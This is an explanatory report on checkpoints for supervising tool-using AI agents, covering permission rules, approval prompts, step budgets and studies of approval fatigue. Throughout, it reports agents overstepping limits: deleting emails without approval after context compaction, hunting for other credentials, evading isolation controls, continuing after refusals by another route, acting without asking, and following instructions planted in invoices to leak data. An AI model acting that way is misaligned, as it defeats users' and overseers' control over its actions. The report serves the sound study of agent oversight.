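# Human supervision of AI agents that use tools: which checkpoints work and what they cost

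## Where can a person step into an agent's work?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, for example to read files, run commands, fill in web forms and send messages. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent often takes dozens of actions between one human message and the next, and some of them, such as making a payment or sending an email, can't be undone. The people who run agents therefore use checkpoints, which are points where a person, a rule or a limit can stop or change what an agent does, or reject its result. Checkpoints include ruling out certain actions in advance, approving a plan or a single action, checking on work in progress, capping its length or spending, and inspecting the result. They take up people's attention, slow the work down and sometimes block things that were fine. Most of the evidence on what checkpoints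 catch and on these drawbacks dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns coding agents and agents that operate browsers, email and files.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to match October's supplier invoices against the bank statement and email the unpaid total to the finance director. The agent has tools for reading files, running scripts, deleting files and sending email.

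Two pieces of software share the job. The model produces only text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call: a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The scaffold (many developers say "harness") is the ordinary software around the model, which assembles what the model reads, runs the tool calls and returns the results. A run might go like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bookkeeper's request, some general instructions and a description of each tool. The model returns a tool call to list the October folder.
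2. The scaffold runs the call, adds the list of 42 files to the record and sends the whole record back. The model requests the contents of the invoices and the bank statement.
3. With those in the record, the model writes a short script that pairs invoices with payments. The scaffold runs it. Five invoices have no matching payment, and two of the five look like copies of one bill.
4. The model requests the deletion of one copy. The scaffold deletes it.
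5. The model requests an email to the finance director with the total of the remaining four. The scaffold sends it.
6. The model returns a closing message with no tool call in it, and the scaffold takes that as the end of the run.

This cycle is the agent loop, each pass through it is a step, and the record of calls and results is the trace. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes it for Claude Code. The two sources define "turn" differently, which matters to anyone setting a limit. Anthropic counts each pass as a turn, while Bolin's turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply and may contain hundreds of tool calls.

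The model does not access the mailbox directly. At step 5, the scaffold has the complete email, including the address, before sending it. A person or a rule can hold an action at this point, between the model's request and the scaffold's execution of it, before it has any effect. In Claude Code, developers can attach their own code there to intercept, change or block a call. A refusal need not end the run. The scaffold returns a rejection in place of the tool's result, and according to Anthropic the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A bookkeeper who refuses the deletion at step 4 might next see a request to move the file somewhere else.

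If an agent asks the user about an irreversible action only after taking it, the user's answer can't change the outcome. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking at that point as "notification rather than control".

### The checkpoints in order

Two kinds of checkpoint come before the run. One is a standing rule, in which a person decides in advance whether the agent may always take a kind of action, must ask first, or may never take it. The bookkeeper might allow reading, require the agent to ask before sending any email, and forbid deletion. In Claude Code, the scaffold checks the "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match. These rules match the text of a command rather than its effect. Anthropic warns that a rule against one form of a command misses the same program when the model invokes it another way. In the invoice task,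 a rule against the deletion tool would not stop the agent from deleting files with a script.

Plan approval is the other early checkpoint. The agent investigates without changing anything and writes a plan, which a person accepts or rejects. If the plan reads "match invoices, remove duplicates, email total", the bookkeeper can strike out the middle item before any file is at risk. But a plan can't cover what nobody has found yet, so if the duplicates only turn up at step 3, the plan may not mention them.

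During the run, an approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or denies one tool call. Claude Code's prompt shows the command and offers yes, no, and usually a yes that also covers similar commands from then on. For shell commands, that broader approval carries over into later sessions on the same project. Periodic confirmation pauses the run after a set time or number of steps, such as every ten steps, until somebody says to continue. A person can also watch the trace live and interrupt when something looks wrong, but the agent does not wait, so an email goes out unless the watcher interrupts first. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends plan previews, confirmation of single steps, a way to interrupt or take over, and a preference for actions that people can reverse. An agent that saves an email as a draft makes it much easier for a person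 to check the email before it is sent.

A scaffold can also let the agent work on its own and hand a decision to a person only when something looks risky, which is called escalation. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence among the usual triggers. To detect when to escalate, the scaffold can use a fixed rule or a permission classifier, which is a separate model that evaluates each tool call before it runs.

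A step budget ends a run after a fixed number of steps or a fixed amount of time, tokens or money. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such limits in all the main agent frameworks, but developers can leave them out or attach them to the wrong part of the program. Anthropic's kit for building agents has caps on turns and spending, but neither has a default value. A budget applies regardless of what the actions are, so a cap of five steps in the invoice task would allow the deletion and the email and block only the closing message.

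A person can review the work after the agent finishes. The bookkeeper can add up the invoices again and send a correction, but cannot unsend the first email. Review also depends on the error being visible, and some errors are silent defects, which the available checks do not reveal. For example, if one of the four invoices was in euros and the script added it as pounds, the total would look normal.

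### An enforced gate and a sentence in the prompt

A rule such as "Ask me before you email anyone" can be a setting in the scaffold or a line in the model's instructions. A setting makes the scaffold hold the email whatever the model produces, while a written instruction works only if the model follows it. When the model does follow it, the user can't tell the difference, since the agent asks either way. Anthropic states that in Claude Code, written instructions shape what the model tries, but only the scaffold determines what it may do. Many products use both. Codex's prompt, for example, includes directions on when to ask for permission and a description of its sandbox (a restricted area in which commands run). The sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from outside servers have to supply their own protection, according to Bolin.

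Models sometimes break a written rule they can see. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents chose the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials despite an explicit prohibition. Backup deletion accounted for most of these choices, and without that scenario the rate was 4.6%.

An agent can also lose the instruction to wait for approval. When a long run nears the limit on how much text the model can take in, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. Summaries tend to keep the goal but drop its conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after reports of an agent that deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when given a prompt that amounted to "continue",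 it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13, which is still too many for repetition to be a reliable safeguard.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran a cleaner version with five models in simulated workplaces. Agents crossed their limits in 87% of runs when the summary left the limits out and in none when it kept them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% measures how often agents cross limits that are missing from the summary, not how often summaries lose them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that about one of three user rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Together, these results suggest that a rule in the prompt helps a lot while it stays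 there, but is unreliable in a long run because it may be lost.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared writing a policy into the prompt with enforcing it in code, using the same policy and model. Attacks on the agent succeeded 22% of the time with no defence, 17% with the policy in the prompt and 4% with the policy enforced in code. The agent completed 86% of ordinary tasks both with no defence and with the policy in the prompt, but only 75% with the policy enforced in code, a loss of about one in eight of the tasks it had otherwise completed.

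Enforcing a policy on an agent's actions can increase the number of tasks it completes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a simulated airline desk whose tools would carry out any well-formed request, even a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. Adding four small programs that checked each change against the policy before it ran raised the success rate of a small, older model from 29.6% to 42.0%. Blocking forbidden changes did not sacrifice successful tasks, because those changes would have made the tasks fail anyway. A stronger model also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, in a single unreplicated test.

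An approval step works only if the person's answer controls whether the action runs. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, replayed 59 publicly shared workflows that had an approval step and pressed Reject in each. Four went ahead anyway. Three of those did not check the answer, and one followed its rejection path but then recorded the item as approved. Approved actions can also fail to run. In tests of one framework, half of them never ran after a pause. Anyone can easily test whether a rejected action still runs, for example by rejecting a message and checking the recipient's inbox.

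The written instruction is still useful, because an agent that tends to ask may stop at an action nobody thought to write a rule for. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) recommends training models to hesitate, giving them an easy way to ask, and setting a hard boundary in case both fail.

### What can go wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a harmful action, and all four could apply in the invoice task.

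The deletion at step 4 is overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. The bookkeeper had asked only for a total. In another case, from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. An agent can also make an honest mistake because it has a wrong belief about the situation. For example, it might take the October folder for a working copy when it is the company's only one. It might also follow instructions planted in material it reads, such as a line in tiny print on a supplier's invoice telling any AI system to forward the bank statement to an outside address. Finally, the model might pursue an aim of its own.

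Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this last cause in practice. By September, however, Ying and colleagues cited evaluations and real deployments in which agents had got around isolation controls and reached resources they had no permission to use. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether any of that shows an aim of the model's own or only extreme overreach. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that should download one invoice but instead uploads far more. A malicious banner may have replaced the agent's goal, its upload permission may have been too broad, or it may have read the task too generously.

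A gate on the action can hold the upload whatever caused the agent to attempt it. Other checkpoints depend more on the cause. Plan approval can catch overreach that the plan reveals, but a planted instruction usually enters after the plan has been approved. A prompt that relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing offers little protection against a model that has an incentive to mislead.

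### Catch rate, false stops and cost

Two rates describe how well a checkpoint sorts actions. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that it stops, out of all those that reach it. The false-stop rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Anthropic reports that its permission classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, a catch rate of 83%, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. With so few harmful cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

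A checkpoint takes up the reviewer's time, makes the agent wait, and can block good work. The wait can be much longer than the review. An approval that takes the bookkeeper twenty seconds delays the email by an hour if the prompt appears at the start of an hour-long lunch break.

The catch rate means little on its own. Suppose the firm's agents make 1,010 tool calls in a month, 10 of them harmful, and each prompt takes a person twenty seconds.

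| Checkpoint | Harmful calls stopped (of 10) | Acceptable calls stopped (of 1,000) | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse every call | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ask a person about every call | 9 | 10 | 5.6 hours |
| Ask only about emails and deletions (60 calls) | 7 | 2 | 20 minutes |

Refusing every call stops all harmful actions and takes none of the reviewer's time, but the firm gets no more from the agents than if they were switched off. Of the other two options, asking about every call stops two more harmful actions and takes a little over five more hours of a person's time each month. Whether that is worth the time depends on how serious those two actions are, for example whether they would misfile invoices or empty accounts.

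The nine catches in the third row also depend on the person still reading by the thousandth prompt. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or hurried requests can make reviews worse, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since a flawless reviewer in the table's example would accept 99%.

Because harmful calls are rare, most of a checkpoint's stops can be wrong even if it stops only a small share of acceptable calls. If 10 of about 1,000 calls were harmful, a checkpoint that caught 8 of them and stopped 5% of the acceptable calls would make 58 stops, 50 of them mistaken. Reddy and colleagues found that one gate in their system, on cancellations, was right all 161 times it fired, while another was right 5% of the time.

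Small error rates also add up over a long run. At a false-stop rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 100 checked calls has about a one-in-three chance of being stopped by mistake at least once, if the errors are independent. The agent can retry if it finds another way to do the job, but if the stop requires a person, it has to wait until that person comes back.

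## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time. This suggests that a person who answers every approval prompt stops far fewer harmful calls than the nine out of ten assumed in the table for the invoice firm.

### 1,053 testers, one planted command each

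Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

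Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused and 910 approved. In a sample this large, chance would shift the refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's permission classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. That drop looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the low overall refusal rate. If everyone had refused as often as the early group, the rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%.

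The drop may also be partly due to differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the late group may have contained more careless people, because someone who clicks without reading gets through 50 prompts sooner.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, the invoice firm's reviewer would stop one or two of the ten harmful calls each month. The review would probably also take less than 5.6 hours, since someone who clicks straight through does not spend twenty seconds on each prompt.

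### Why a 97% approval rate proves little by itself

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests, and by August the rate had risen to 97%. Anthropic takes the 97% rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't prove it, because most requests are harmless and careful users would approve those too.

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show whether they catch harmful actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. One reviewer reads every request and refuses the 10 harmful ones, plus 20 others that seem like a waste of time. A second reviewer refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the first stops every harmful action and the second will usually stop none. To tell them apart, you need each reviewer's catch rate (the share of harmful requests they refuse) and false-stop rate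 (the share of harmless requests they refuse).

The experiment measured how often testers refused a dangerous prompt, but Anthropic does not say how often they refused harmless ones. Users in general refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so some of them did notice the danger. After 50 prompts, they refused the dangerous one about 5% of the time, so the danger hardly affected their answers.

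The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret. Users may have grown less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer objectionable commands, or the people who refused most often may have switched to another mode. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests they will object to some kinds of request, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

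### How habituation works

Psychologists call this problem habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. According to the theory in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), a person who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental model of it, and the brain automatically compares each later warning with that model. If the two look alike, the person responds to the remembered warning and pays less attention to the one on the screen, even without deciding to be careless.

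In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) had people answer the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed the text inside it. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. The similarity to Anthropic's 13.6% is a coincidence, since the tasks were very different. The study had no group with few repetitions, so it could not measure the effect of repetition. Their 2014 paper, *Harder to Ignore?*, added such a group and found that people who saw many repetitions were about a third as likely to respond to the change as those who saw few. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is proportionally about the same.

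Both of those experiments showed people many dialogs in a short session, which few people experience in ordinary life. The 2018 study by Vance and colleagues included a slower test. Students installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging their credit card or deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on the list. They saw just under five warnings a day. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%.

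The students knew the rule throughout, so ignorance can't explain the fall. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. An agent's user can learn the same thing, because approving a bad command often has no immediate visible effect.

Habituation to harmless messages can also spread to a warning the person has never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a notice about their score. A single security warning appeared after either the first picture or the fifteenth. People who had already dismissed 14 notices were less attentive to the warning and less likely to heed it, and the effect depended on how closely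 the warning resembled the notices. To check whether tiredness was the cause, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. Tired people should have reacted slowly to the duck too, and the researchers concluded that tiredness was not the cause.

The term "approval fatigue" is a little misleading, because a break relieves tiredness more than it reverses habituation. In the 2018 study, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains over a five-day week and found that attention to warnings partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

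### What carries over to agents

A coding agent's approval prompts create all the conditions for habituation. They share one design, and nearly all concern harmless actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users facing hundreds of prompts per session, compared with five a day in the phone study. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

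But the students rejected 87% of risky apps at first, while Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands early on. Habituation during the study can't explain a gap that existed near the start, although the testers may already have been habituated by other work.

Part of the gap probably comes from the difference between the tasks. The students only had to recognise one of four phrases they had memorised, and more than a third of the warnings they saw contained one. An agent's user has no such list. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the agent picks its commands as the task unfolds, so the user has to work out both what a command would do and whether it fits the job. Sometimes the user can't tell from the prompt what a command would do. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains, so even someone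 who reads the prompt carefully can approve something harmful.

Users also differ in how well they understand what they are approving. Claude Code's prompts are written for users who understand shell commands, as most of its users do. Anthropic decided that it could not expect this of the typical user of Cowork, its product for general office work, so it put the agent's code inside a sealed virtual machine instead. The bookkeeper in the invoice example would not understand a script that the agent asked to run.

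Older research on phones shows that people can also fail to notice a request. In the laboratory part of Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues' *Android Permissions* (2012), only 17% of participants looked at an app's permissions while installing it, and 42% did not know that permissions existed, according to slides by co-author Egelman (2012). An agent's approval prompt stops the work until somebody answers, so people at least see it, even if they don't read it.

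### How people escape the prompts

Many users of coding agents arrange to see fewer prompts, or none. The simplest way is to click "don't ask again". A user can also write a standing rule that allows a whole class of commands, or start the session in a mode that bypasses permissions altogether. Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code as of June 2026:

| Workaround | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
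| Used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with permissions bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules are narrow, such as permission to run a code formatter, and do little harm. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them over the network, so an agent with that permission can do almost anything it could do with shell commands. Both figures appear to be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule had written one this broad.

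These workarounds make prompts less protective than the experiment alone would suggest. Suppose dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and people catch 13.6% of the ones they are asked to approve. If people see no prompts in a quarter of sessions, the overall catch rate is about 10%, and broad rules in the remaining sessions lower it further.

That estimate is rough, partly because bypassing the prompts isn't always reckless. Some people run the agent in a sandbox, where it can do less damage. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% by letting the agent work freely inside a boundary. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it was running. They seem to have shifted from checking each step to watching the general direction of the work.

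*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect on the files clear. Some reports involved both problems. Review therefore failed more often in these reports because the user wasn't asked than because a prompt was unclear. Since the paper studied only cases of harm, its counts can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm.

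### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look for one telling detail, such as the name of the file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

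Respondents said they check more carefully when a request seems risky, with 76.6% doing so when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when the request is unexpected. Nearly everyone was comfortable with read-only requests, but 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never grant full administrator rights. If the agent ran in an isolated environment, 82.2% were more willing to approve its requests.

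Skimming requests for deletions and surprises is a sensible way to ration attention, but it depends on risky requests looking risky. A reviewer who does this could approve a request to read a password file, because it only reads data, or a request to run a familiar script that the agent edited ten minutes earlier.

People check even less carefully once they are used to the requests or have a deadline. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect this is an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing that the requests were all similar, and also said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Several said they approved requests because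 they had something to deliver.

Salerno and colleagues conclude from this that a long run of approvals may only show that the person was in a hurry, which is a problem for tools that use past answers to predict what someone would allow. If a developer approves 40 similar requests without reading them, a system that learns from those answers will learn to approve the forty-first.

Refusing a request may also fail to stop what the user objects to. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals and could not tell whether its new method respected them. A refusal can mean that the command is a bad idea or that the whole approach is, and the usual prompt does not distinguish the two.

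People appear more attentive in the survey than in the experiment. In another survey question, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions. These respondents were different people from Anthropic's testers and had volunteered for a survey on the subject, so both results can be accurate. Still, people are poor judges of their own security habits, which is why *The Fog of Warnings* measured behaviour instead of asking people about it.

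### Which way the experiment could be wrong

Several features of Anthropic's study could have made the testers perform worse than developers would at work. They were not working in their own codebases, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. People in experiments also tend to assume that the organisers will keep them safe. Vance and colleagues were concerned enough about this to falsely tell participants in their Batman sorting task that it would load random outside websites at their own risk. Anthropic does not describe a similar precaution or explain how the vendor paid the testers. If they received a flat fee for finishing, they had a reason to rush.

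Their expertise is also uncertain. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but its chart caption calls them "paid developers", as reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* by the software developer Willison (2026). If many of them could not read shell commands fluently, working developers would probably do better.

Other features of the test made dangerous actions easier to catch than they would be in real use. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, and because it replaced an ordinary prompt, it may have been unrelated to the task. Real overreach is harder to spot because it tends to look like a reasonable next step.

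People seem to miss some types of dangerous command more often than others. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from an informal browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that went outside the task's scope, for example by reading stored credentials. They missed 52.5% of the commands that ran harmful code through a script with a familiar name, even though the game displayed the code just above the prompt.

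The players caught about two thirds of the threats, roughly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers. They had been told to expect threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Some caught every threat by refusing nearly every command. Only 20.8% of players stopped every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command when they are looking for one. People are rarely looking for one at work, where weeks may pass without a dangerous command. Anthropic's testers met one in a single session, so in this respect Anthropic's experiment probably overstates how often people catch dangerous commands in daily use.

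Each tester saw only one planted command, because finding one would have made them suspicious of a second. The result is therefore an average that doesn't show how individuals differ. Perhaps about one tester in seven reads everything and would catch nearly every such command, or perhaps all of them read about one prompt in seven. An employer could find the careful reviewers and give them the important decisions only in the first case, because in the second everyone is equally careful.

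Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a low human score, because it published the result in the announcement that made its automatic alternative the default. The vendor recorded the answers, which makes a false count less likely, but Anthropic could still have chosen commands or conditions that suited its product. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check how dangerous they looked. Willison found it easy to believe that constant prompts lead to careless approval, and called for independent confirmation only of the article's separate results on planted instructions. The earlier academic studies, by researchers with no such product to promote, also make a low catch rate plausible.

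These biases would have to hide more than five sixths of what people normally catch for the true figure to reach the nine in ten assumed for the invoice firm. A figure two or three times as high as 13.6% is easier to believe, at least for developers protecting their own work, but it would still mean that people approve most dangerous commands. A careful person working on an important system may do much better than that. In March, Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

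## What should an approval request show?

The content of a request affects how many harmful actions people catch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved 55.0% of harmful requests when the prompt gave only a short description, but 24.2% when it also showed the exact action, the user's original restriction and the effect of earlier steps. Reviewers took about twice as long to answer the fuller version.

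### The designer's choices

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask people to approve actions during the run. Across those products and several research prototypes, designers had made different choices about these five things:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command, a batch of actions, a plan, a set of file changes, a wider permission |
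| How much one answer covers | This command, this tool call, the whole plan, the whole session |
| What triggers the request | Every action, leaving a sandbox, a match with a list of dangerous commands, an estimate of high risk |
| Which answers the person can give | Allow or deny, always allow, edit, deny with a comment |
| How much the request shows | A bare question, the raw command, the command with its risks, the changed lines of a file, a summary that opens into detail |

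According to Wang and colleagues, designers tend to give the most informative displays to the least common requests. A person reviewing a file edit may see which lines will change. But most requests are to run a single command, and the person usually sees only that command.

A command can be much harder to understand than its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt from Codex, whose user had asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. The only change to the file was from "hello" to "replaced". The user could also choose not to be asked again about the editing command, which would have let Codex use it on other files without approval.

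The same researchers built a file system that shows effects instead. It keeps an agent's changes in a separate area and lists the files that would change, and the user then keeps or discards the changes. This works for files because the changes can be held until the user decides, but an email takes effect as soon as it is sent.

LangChain, a toolkit for developers who build their own agents, lets the reviewer change a proposed call, while ChatGPT's options mostly set how far the permission extends. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, a request shows the tool and its inputs, and the reviewer can approve the call, reject it with feedback or edit the inputs. The developer chooses which tools require approval and can add a condition, for example to ask only about emails to addresses outside the firm. ChatGPT shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing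 app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options that include denying the action, allowing it once, allowing low-risk actions from then on, and always allowing it.

Editing would let the bookkeeper in the invoice example correct a wrong address and send the email without another round of requests. But LangChain warns that a large edit can make the model reconsider its approach and run the tool again, which here could send a second email.

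Even a well-designed approval request is useless if the agent doesn't show it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking, even when set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft and, when questioned, replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. ChatGPT, in its ordinary chat mode, asked about every action that had a permission setting, and users could not turn this off. Since June, OpenAI has let users choose when connected apps ask.

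### A permitted action that completes a forbidden job

Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to reconcile the supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. This is the central example in the paper by Hossain and colleagues, and it goes wrong like this:

1. The agent opens the invoices, which it has permission to read.
2. It reads a note from a supplier that contains planted instructions.
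3. Following those instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It has permission to create files.
4. It asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

The request at step 4 looks fine because the bookkeeper has permitted the email tool and the auditor is an approved recipient. Even someone who reads the whole prompt can't tell from the file's name that it contains rows the auditor was not supposed to get. To see the problem, the bookkeeper has to connect the attachment with step 3 and with the words "summary totals only".

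Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure, in which an action that is permitted on its own completes a job that the user has forbidden. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the tool call alone.

In this example, the bookkeeper could open the attachment and see the rows, but that would not help if the contents didn't show where the data came from. A single total might include figures from a client whose records were off limits, and the bookkeeper could not tell by looking at it.

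Cumulative failures can happen without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total. Three $90 purchases are each within the first limit but together exceed the second. A reviewer who sees one purchase at a time could judge each one correctly and still miss the violation. The order of events can also hide a violation. In another example, an insurer's agent checks a customer's past losses of $210,000 against a limit of $250,000. A later document adds $75,000, which puts the total over the limit, but nobody checks again.

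Agents also gather forbidden material by themselves. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. The models that completed the most tasks took a shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting too much data early. They rarely needed to, since for 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without exceeding its authority. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt the models, so these rates don't show how common the behaviour is in everyday work.

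In one of their examples, an agent drafting a follow-up email searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra detail. A request to send that email would show the recipient and the text, but not where the text came from. The searches only read data, and nearly all the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed were comfortable with requests of that kind.

### One request, shown four ways

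Hossain and colleagues tested four displays on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per display. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps.

The first display was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact inputs to the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends showing these inputs so users can prevent data leaks. The third display added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

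The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them according to four principles:

- Quote the user's restriction word for word. In the invoice example, "summary totals only" appears at the top of the screen.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, as recorded by the software and not as described by the agent. An approval must apply only to that exact action, because otherwise the agent could change the file or the recipient after the person has agreed.
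- State the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. Just above the buttons, the bookkeeper reads that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor.
- Link each claim to the events that support it, and show any missing evidence as missing.

The ledger does not label the action a violation. The reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

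| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

### More information or better organisation?

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Between the first display and the third, approvals of harmful requests fell by 22.5 percentage points, from 66 of 120 to 39 of 120. The median time more than doubled, and participants rated the work considerably more demanding. The third display added the user's instructions and the log together, so the study can't separate their effects. If the instructions caused most of the drop, a designer could get much of the benefit by adding one sentence quoted from them to an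 ordinary prompt.

The evidence that better organisation helps is weaker. The ledger's users approved 29 of 120 harmful requests, ten fewer than the log's users. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may help a great deal or not at all. Its users were also about five seconds faster, though the interval for that difference barely excludes zero. Even if the ledger only saves those five seconds, it is a better choice than the log, provided that its statements are correct.

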